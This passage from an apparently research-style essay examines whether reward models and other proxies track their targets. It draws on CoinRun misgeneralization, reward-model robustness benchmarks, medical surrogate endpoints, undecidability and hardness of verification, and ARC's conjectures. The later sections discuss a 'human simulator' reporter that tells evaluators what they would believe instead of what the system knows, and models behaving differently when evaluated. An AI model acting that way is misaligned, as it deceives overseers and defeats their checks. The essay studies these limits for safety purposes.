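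Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't seeking it, but left open whether the agent was running right or heading for the wall. To find out, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right. Yet the critic, which learns to predict future reward, gave its highest values when the agent was just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no detectable difference to those values. The agent's behavior had substituted moving right for reaching the coin, while the critic's values had substituted being near the wall. The critic's failure is more relevant to reward models, because a critic also produces scores that steer training.

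Another agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure only if its designers wanted it to find lines rather than yellow things. The training reward was consistent with both goals, so the test showed what the agent had learned but not that it had learned the wrong thing.

### Rewording the inputs of reward models

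RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models, had a problem similar to the one with the coin. In all its mathematics problems, the correct response put its final answer in a LaTeX box and the incorrect one put it under a heading marked "Answer". A program that only looked for the box would have scored 100% on these problems. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats in *reWordBench*, and a reward model's accuracy fell from more than 95% to 73%. Scoring by format alone would have given 0% after the swap, so this model was also tracking something else, but the swap changed which response it scored higher in at least a fifth of the pairs.

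The 28 kinds of edit included typing errors, paraphrases, and adding the comment "bad" to every line of a correct program and "good" to every line of an incorrect one. None of these edits should change which response is better. Of the seven ordinary classifiers tested, the one with the highest accuracy on the original benchmark was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 kinds of edit, so the edits changed the ranking of reward models as well as their scores.

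Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The table shows how often this model and a normally trained one preferred the better response.

| Category | Normal training, original inputs | Normal training, edited inputs | With the penalty, original inputs | With the penalty, edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
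| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original inputs in every category but raised it on edited inputs in three of the four. Although training used only paraphrases, the penalty also helped with very different edits. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, or supplied picks for further training, another language model usually preferred the results from the reward model trained with the penalty, choosing them in up to 59% of comparisons.

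Deleting part of the input can also show what a proxy tracks. Whether an answer such as "76 degrees" is correct depends on the question, so a proxy for correctness has to give different scores when the question is removed. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, found that removing the problem statement barely changed the scores that leading reward models gave to solutions. Changing numbers in the solution or disrupting its reasoning had a large effect. The models were apparently checking mostly whether a solution was internally consistent, which it can be even if it solves the wrong problem.

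### Edits that change more than one thing

In the toy example, an edit can change length and nothing else, because the example includes only two features. Real text is harder to edit this way. In *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o rewrote responses to change one attribute, but it regularly changed others as well. One test varied whether a film review began with a vowel, which should make no difference to its score. The researchers had added typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel. GPT-4o rewrote one of these to begin with a consonant and, without being asked, also corrected the spelling. The score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A tester who compared the two versions would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

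Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, reversing the first change. When GPT-4o changed the review back so that it began with a vowel, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because both include the same corrections.

The same correction can make a bias towards length look much smaller. The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers that GPT-4o made longer or shorter and then changed back. Between each original and its first rewrite, the longer version scores 0.019 higher on average. Between the two rewrites, the difference is only 0.002, and the longer version scores lower in three of the eight pairs. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect, but they fit the paper's broader finding that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons.

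That finding doesn't contradict the *RM-Bench* results described earlier, in which reward models favored wrong responses that were more elaborate. Those responses differed in detail and formatting as well as length. The double rewrite also assumes that the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and that their effect on the score simply adds to that of the attribute. The first assumption is hard to defend for length, because a rewriter has to add content to make an answer longer, and the quality of that content may affect the score.

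An edit can also change a verdict just because the model is sensitive to small changes in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested a language model on 919 medical questions. Changing the patient's gender changed its answer to 14.9% of them, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence of gender bias. When they compared the edits in an earlier medical study with paraphrases of similar size, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and about 6 would be expected by chance at the usual 5% level. The method can still detect real bias. It showed a clear effect of gender when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies. The study tested language models, not reward models, but the same comparison would be useful for both.

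A large change in a proxy's score is not a mistake if the target changes too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to exaggerate one of five features at a time. To check whether people's preferences changed too, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 response pairs per feature. Models preferred responses with lists 89.5% of the time and longer responses 60.1% of the time. These rates alone would overstate the bias toward lists, because people liked the lists too. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The average disagreement rate over all five features was 39.4%.

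Retraining on examples that labeled the exaggerated version as worse reduced average disagreement to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about 4 or 5 for lists and flattery. The original models had not favored lists or flattery more than people did, so training against these features overcorrected. A tester who measured only how strongly the scores responded to each feature would have counted the overcorrection as an improvement.

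### Substitute endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have checked proxies against interventions for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as heart rhythm or tumor growth, that a trial uses in place of an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives.

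The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, it enrolled 1,498 patients with at least six extra beats an hour and gave 755 of them encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months. Their full report in 1991 counted 63 deaths among patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among those on placebo (3.5%). The review estimates a slightly larger increase, 2.5-fold (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). It also argues that doctors later extended the result too far, to kinds of heart disease the trial didn't include.

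*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. An invented example with 1,000 patients in each group shows how this can happen:

| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent extra beats | 500 patients, 50 deaths (10%) | 100 patients, 15 deaths (15%) |
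| Few extra beats | 500 patients, 20 deaths (4%) | 900 patients, 81 deaths (9%) |
| **All patients** | **70 deaths** | **96 deaths** |

The drug cuts the number of patients with frequent extra beats from 500 to 100. In both groups, those patients are more likely to die. If the death rates had stayed at 10% for patients with frequent extra beats and 4% for the rest, the drug would have reduced deaths from 70 to 46. But it also raises every patient's risk by 5 percentage points, independently of the extra beats, so deaths rise to 96. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* lists direct effects like this as the first reason why a measurement can predict survival even when treatment-induced changes in it don't predict changes in survival.

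In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that would exclude such cases. He wanted a surrogate for which a valid test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, the key requirement is that the surrogate captures all of the outcome's dependence on the treatment. If T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, then

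risk of T given S and Z = risk of T given S.

The surrogate must also predict the outcome. The extra beats in the invented example do, but they fail the first requirement, because patients with few extra beats have a 4% risk on placebo and a 9% risk on the drug.

The trial-reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice". One difficulty is that checking the equation for a drug requires data on how many patients die with and without it. A trial large enough to provide these data already shows whether the drug reduces deaths, which is what the surrogate was meant to predict.

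Researchers therefore also look for patterns across trials. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a framework with three levels of evidence. The weakest is a plausible biological link. The second is an association between surrogate and outcome in individual patients, and the extra heartbeats met this level. The strongest is evidence from many randomized trials that treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more.

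Even well-studied surrogates can have weak evidence at the third level. *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* compared 15 breast cancer trials. PFS2 is, broadly, how long patients live before their cancer progresses for a second time. Treatment effects on PFS2 explained 51% of the variation in treatment effects on overall survival. The correlation was 0.714, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.204 to 0.893. *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* sets out criteria from the German institute IQWiG, which count a correlation as high only if the lower end of that interval is at least 0.85.

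Decision-makers often have less evidence than this. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* reviewed cancer drug appraisals by NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. Only 6 of the 37 possible surrogates it identified had a reported measure of association with the final outcome.

A correlation across trials can also mislead. In simulations of cancer screening, *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* found that an invalid surrogate could still correlate significantly with mortality across trials, and that a valid one could have a correlation far from 1. An invalid surrogate might correlate with mortality if some trials screen people more thoroughly than others, because more thorough screening could have larger effects on both measures even though one doesn't cause the other.

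### Agreement about effects

These examples suggest that a proxy should agree with its target about the effects of interventions as well as about individual cases. A proxy that gives the target's value in every case that can arise will also get every effect right, because an effect is the difference between two of those values. Extra heartbeats were only correlated with death, since most patients who had them survived, and a drug can alter a correlation.

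How much this matters depends on the use. In the invented example, patients with extra beats die more often whether or not they take the drug, so a doctor can rely on extra beats to identify the patients at most risk, but not to decide whether to prescribe the drug. Using a reward model to monitor a chatbot is like identifying the patients at risk, and using it to train the chatbot is like deciding whether to prescribe.

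Pairwise accuracy resembles the second level of medical evidence, because it measures whether better responses get higher scores. Evidence at the third level would come from doing many training runs against the same reward model, having people judge the results of each, and checking whether the runs that raised the score more also improved the responses more. The runs would need to cover different amounts of optimization. In OpenAI's experiments the gold score rose and then fell, so a developer who had made only short runs would have found that higher reward model scores went with better responses.

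### What editing can't settle

Someone has to choose which features to vary. The CoinRun researchers could tell whether the agent was tracking the wall or the direction only because they thought of making the wall permeable. Recent work tries to reduce this reliance on guesswork. *BiasReducer* (2026) corrects reward models using rewrites that change length and other attributes, but the list of attributes is still fixed in advance. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates candidate explanations for why a reward model preferred one response to another. It then adds the feature named in an explanation to the lower-scoring response, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and rescores both. An explanation that passes both checks has good support for that pair of responses, but a feature that appears in none of the explanations goes untested.

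*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to list irrelevant features by listing relevant ones. A language model names the attributes that make an answer good, such as factuality, and writes versions of the answer that are better or worse in one of them. The reward model also trains on pairs of answers matched with an unrelated question, and learns to give both answers in a pair the same score. On edits like those in *reWordBench*, this training raised accuracy by up to 9.1 percentage points and gave the best results for 21 of 23 kinds of edit. But the list is only a partial description of the target, and the reward model may learn to ignore anything the list leaves out.

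Even with a complete list of features, changing one at a time covers only a few combinations. With ten yes-or-no features, a tester who starts from one answer and changes each feature in turn tries 11 of the 1,024 possible versions. A reward model that makes a mistake only when an answer is long, flattering and full of jargon could pass all 11. In the extreme case of the circuits described earlier, which fail only when 30 bits match a particular pattern, flipping each of those bits in turn covers 31 of more than a billion patterns. Like any finite set of tests, edited cases can prove equivalence only if the tester has reason to exclude rules that depend on untested combinations.

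Some features are hard to vary on their own. *DynaCF* (2026) measures how much a reward model's preference changes when a rewriter removes surface features such as formatting or tone. If no valid rewrite is available, it sets the measured sensitivity to zero. This may be practical for training, but in testing, that zero isn't evidence that the reward model ignores the feature.

Other features can't be changed alone because of the case itself. Nobody can shorten a list of the first 300 primes to 200 words and keep it correct, but replacing one prime with a wrong number is enough to show that length and correctness are different properties. A closed, straight-sided figure has as many angles as sides, so no edit that keeps it closed and straight-sided can reveal which of the two a proxy counts. The proxy's verdicts on such figures are the same either way, so the tester only needs to know whether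 the proxy could ever be given an open figure, where the two counts can differ.

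## Can inspection or proof establish what tests cannot?

Nobody has to test whether closed, straight-sided figures have as many angles as sides, because a proof covers all of them, including those that nobody has drawn. A proof can cover every input to a program in the same way. Suppose the target for a whole number n is n(n + 1)/2, and the proxy is a program that adds up 1 + 2 + … + n one number at a time. Both give 1 when n is 1. If they match at some n, they also match at the next number, because the program then adds n + 1, and

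n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2.

So they match at every n, provided the computer can store numbers of any size. Testing alone could never rule out a program that switches to another rule at some huge number, as quus does, but anyone who reads this program's code can see that it doesn't switch.

### Writing down the proxy and the target

A proof of equivalence needs an exact definition of both the proxy and the target. The proxy usually has one, even if it is a trained reward model, because its architecture and weights fix every score it gives. But the target is usually something like helpfulness, which nobody has a formula for, and the way people use the word may not even settle which answers count as helpful.

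A developer can write a formal stand-in for the target and prove that the proxy matches it, but someone still has to judge whether the stand-in is right. This is true even in mathematics. When OpenAI refuted a well-known conjecture about computation in October 2026, it also published a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The computer checks the proof only against the statement as written in Lean, so a person has to judge whether that statement means what was intended. Szeider read the statement in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it has the intended meaning, though with a slightly weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper.

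Proof can also help when only part of the target has a formal definition. In the AppWorld task about a work dinner, a developer could prove that the verifier rejects every run that sends a coworker two requests. This would rule out the loophole Abrich found, even in runs nobody has tried, but it wouldn't show that the verifier is right about anything else.

### Rice's theorem

No program can correctly determine, for every proxy and every target, whether the two are equivalent. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953). If some programs compute functions with a given property and others do not, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its function has that property.

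No algorithm can check, for every proxy and target, whether the two are equivalent. For any program M, we can build a proxy that first runs M, ignores the result, and then computes the target's verdict. This proxy matches the target on every input if M eventually stops, and never gives a verdict if M runs forever. A general equivalence checker could therefore be used to decide whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

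The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which is easy to check. It is also still possible to prove things about a particular program, such as the one that adds up numbers, so designers can choose to write a program they know how to prove correct. Gumbau Mezquita extends the theorem to systems that rewrite their own code, showing that no algorithm can always tell whether a property that holds now will still hold after the next rewrite.

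### Finite circuits and networks

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a circuit with a fixed number of input bits, because someone could in principle try every input. Engineers compare two circuits by giving both the same input and adding a gate that outputs 1 when their outputs differ. The circuits are equivalent if no input makes this combined circuit output 1.

Finding out whether such an input exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Checking a suggested input is easy, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly when it exists. A polynomial-time method would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has disproved. Großmann cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of neural networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit, is also NP-complete.

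Equivalence is harder still to check for transformers that can read inputs of any length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether two idealised transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time method, even if P = NP. A transformer whose size grows only polynomially with N can count to 2 to the power of 2ᴺ, which is about 10³⁰⁸ for N = 10. Two transformers might therefore agree on every string shorter than about that length and still differ on longer ones. No real model will ever receive such a long prompt, so this result matters less in practice than the NP-completeness of the finite case.

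Researchers used to put a figure on the worst case with the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is the conjecture that OpenAI refuted. It concerned 3-SAT, a simple form of satisfiability, and implied that any method needs time 2ᶜⁿ for n variables, for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's time, apart from a polynomial factor, as

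2 to the power of O(n log log n / √log n),

which grows more slowly than any such exponential. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation. Estimates of verification time that assumed ETH have lost their support, but the NP-completeness results stand and P versus NP remains open. The new algorithm doesn't make verification any faster in practice either. Szeider calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

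All these hardness results concern the worst case. Chip designers can routinely prove that a simplified circuit computes the same function as the original, because real circuits have structure that solvers can exploit.

### A trilemma for certifying alignment

In a paper that first appeared in March 2026, Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines these results with the limits of finite testing. An ideal verifier would meet three requirements:

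- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system, with a guarantee that covers all possible inputs.
- Tractability: it finishes in time polynomial in the size of the system.

Agarwal argues that no verifier can meet all three, but that any two are possible together.

| Requirement given up | What the verifier can still provide |
|---|---|
| Tractability | An exact answer for simple specifications and networks of moderate size, after a search that can take exponential time |
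| Completeness | A guarantee that covers only a limited region of inputs |
| Soundness | A quick verdict, such as a benchmark score, that may certify a misaligned system |

The first of two theorems is that a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable. It follows from the hardness of verifying neural networks and, for systems that can run any program, from Rice's theorem. The second is that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete. Agarwal illustrates it with systems that output 1 when a number x between 0 and 1 is above a threshold θ, and otherwise 0. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different outputs only when x is between the two thresholds. If a verifier makes a limited number of queries and all of them miss that gap, it has to give both systems the same verdict. It is then either unsound, because it certifies the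 misaligned system, or incomplete, because it rejects the aligned one.

Each of these theorems concludes that a verifier cannot have all three properties, but their arguments differ, and the second has a flaw. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, but in the proof it can only query the system. A verifier that could read θ would solve the example by comparing θ with 0.05. Agarwal also claims that the second barrier would remain even if P = NP. This is true for a tester who sees only outputs, but if P = NP, one who could read the weights would have a fast and exact way to check simple specifications of ReLU networks.

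Agarwal tests the trilemma on a small network trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. The verifier, interval bound propagation, takes a range of inputs and computes bounds on the resulting values, layer by layer. It certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square but none covering 64% or more. The bounds become too loose when the box is large, so cutting the square into smaller boxes would probably have certified more of it. Agarwal attributes the failures to the second theorem, but the method makes no queries. The network was also only 95% accurate, so it may not have met the requirement everywhere.

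Agarwal says that the trilemma's ingredients are "each well established", and the trilemma adds little to them mathematically. It is more useful for questioning safety claims. Agarwal recommends that anyone making such a claim state which requirement they have relaxed, what their guarantee still covers, and what it leaves out.

### Coincidences in circuits

Even when two circuits are equivalent, there may be no short proof of it. They might just happen to agree on each of a vast number of inputs, with no explanation except a list of every case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, doubts that such surprising patterns ever lack a reason. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be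 3s, we would expect there to be an explanation.

Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. The circuits take 3n bits and return 3n bits. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, there are 1,048,576 inputs that end in ten zeros, and a randomly built circuit has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of returning ten final zeros for each of them. We would expect this to happen about 1,024 times. If we treat the outputs as independent, the chance that it never happens is

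(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) to the power of 2²ⁿ ≈ e to the power of −2ⁿ,

or about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits do have the property. One that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, so it can't return any of the forbidden outputs.

ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier that receives a circuit and a string of advice, and for which both of these hold:

- If a circuit has the property, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept it.
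- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes the verifier accept.

The advice is an explanation, such as "this circuit flips every bit", and doesn't have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the rest. About 37% of such circuits have the property by chance, and the verifier mustn't reject those. Pointing out the untouched bits should therefore be enough for it to accept, but it will then also accept circuits of this kind that lack the property. If ARC replaced 99% with 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt that equality, which would mean that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable.

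The conjecture gives a mathematical version of the difference between accidental and explained agreement. All gold spheres are small, but only by accident, because someone could have made a large one. Possible worlds can't separate accident from explanation in the same way for circuits, because what a circuit computes is a matter of logic, so if it has the property, it has it in every possible world. There still seems to be a difference between a circuit that flips every bit and a tangle of gates in which each of a million inputs just happens not to violate the property. On ARC's definition, the first circuit has an explanation because short advice exists for it, and the conjecture implies that circuits of the second kind either have hidden structure or don't exist.

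This doesn't yet settle anything about proxies. ARC first tried a property closer to equivalence, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input, but dropped it because many random circuits of that kind always give the same output. A verifier could do well by running a few random inputs, without any explanation. The conjecture also guarantees only that good advice exists. Finding it could still be infeasible, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand the advice.

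ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023, and it remains open. An introductory note to *A computational no coincidence principle* on the Alignment Forum says that ARC's confidence in its research agenda depends partly on the conjecture, but that it hadn't worked on the conjecture directly for a while. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably impossible to prove from the usual axioms of mathematics. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, given a plausible extra assumption, a weakened version implies much stronger ones.

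In October 2025, Dunbar and Aaronson took a step towards neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They asked when a wide network with random weights behaves like a random function, with nearly independent outputs for different inputs. Using an approximation for wide networks, they show that the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies, must have an average of zero when its input follows a standard normal distribution. Tanh meets this condition but ReLU doesn't, and in a deep ReLU network the outputs for different inputs become more alike with each layer.

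Dunbar and Aaronson then propose a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. They are agnostic about whether this version is true, but it seems to need a repair. Each output has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of being all negative, so if the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have the property. No verifier could accept all of those and also reject 99% of random networks. Applying the condition to only the first n/2 numbers of each output would make the property rare enough.

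### Two reporters

Sometimes a system has the information needed to give the target's verdict, but the people checking it don't. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system trained on a human engineer's labels to report whether code is correct. The system could learn to report either what its own information indicates about the code or what the engineer would believe.

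| The code | Report of what the system knows | Report of what the engineer would believe |
|---|---|---|
| Works, and the engineer can tell | Correct | Correct |
| Has an obvious bug | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Has a bug that only the system has noticed | Incorrect | Correct |

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses their names for the two kinds of reporter, "direct translator" and "human simulator". The two disagree only where the engineer would be wrong and the system has the information to be right, so no number of cases that the engineer labels correctly can distinguish them.

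Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable. They prove that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, any system that gets the highest possible reward in all circumstances must simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided that training doesn't tend to favor one capable system over another. This is a strong condition because real training does favor some systems over others, so the theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't show that simulators are likely.

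Developers can get some cases from inside the disagreement region. A second engineer could plant a bug that the first one can't find, so the developers would know the right answer. This would expose a reporter that simulates the first engineer, but not one that simulates somebody who knows about the planted bugs. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* makes a related proposal to train a model under evaluators of varying quality and then ask it to answer as if for an ideal one. This might work, but the training data can't show whether the model has a correct idea of what an ideal evaluator would say.

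### What inspection would have to show

Researchers often inspect a network by training a probe to predict some fact from its internal activity. But a probe trained only on code that the engineer can judge has the same problem as the reporter. "This code is correct" and "the engineer would call this code correct" are true of the same training examples, so the probe may have learned to predict either one.

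To tell the reporters apart, researchers would have to find separate internal representations of the bug and of the engineer's opinion. They could then run counterfactual tests to see which one the answer follows. They would also need evidence that the same mechanism produces the answers about code that nobody can check, because a system could use one mechanism for easy code and another for hard code.

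Current evidence falls well short of this. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* summarizes studies from 2022 in which models could often estimate whether their own answers were right, and probes recovered information about truth without labeled examples. These results suggest that models often have knowledge they don't express, but they don't suggest that a probe would pick out truth over human opinion when the two differ. Dunbar and Aaronson mention more recent work that used models' internals to detect hidden triggers, steer behavior and remove knowledge. In 2026, Anthropic tried to suppress Claude Mythos Preview's representations of being evaluated, which is the right general kind of intervention. Such an experiment can show that a representation affects behavior, but not that researchers have found every representation that does.

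Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its outputs. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that inspecting a finished network would be hopeless if its weights were scrambled like this. It proposes watching the network during training instead and recording each piece of structure as it forms.

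ARC wants methods that never assume unseen behavior resembles behavior already seen. Suppose someone wants to know what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, checks 1,000 of them, and finds that 600 do. Sampling would give an estimate of 60%. The kind of method ARC wants would start from a reason to expect 50% and correct it only for the 1,000 numbers checked, which gives about 50.00001%. This estimate can be badly wrong if the starting assumption is wrong, but good behavior in tests can't distort what it predicts for untested cases.

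The method has worked for simple networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. They start with the known distribution of inputs and calculate approximately how each layer changes it, tracking averages, correlations and some finer details. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this beat sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew for rarer events, which random tests are most likely to miss. But these networks had random weights and inputs from a simple known distribution. The result is also an estimate, not a proof, and using it to measure a proxy's errors would again require a formula for the target.

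Trained networks have structure that such estimates don't yet account for, and ARC says it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. ARC also hopes to detect when a system's output looks good for the wrong reasons, as a human simulator's would on code with a hidden bug. According to its overview, nobody has yet stated that hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.
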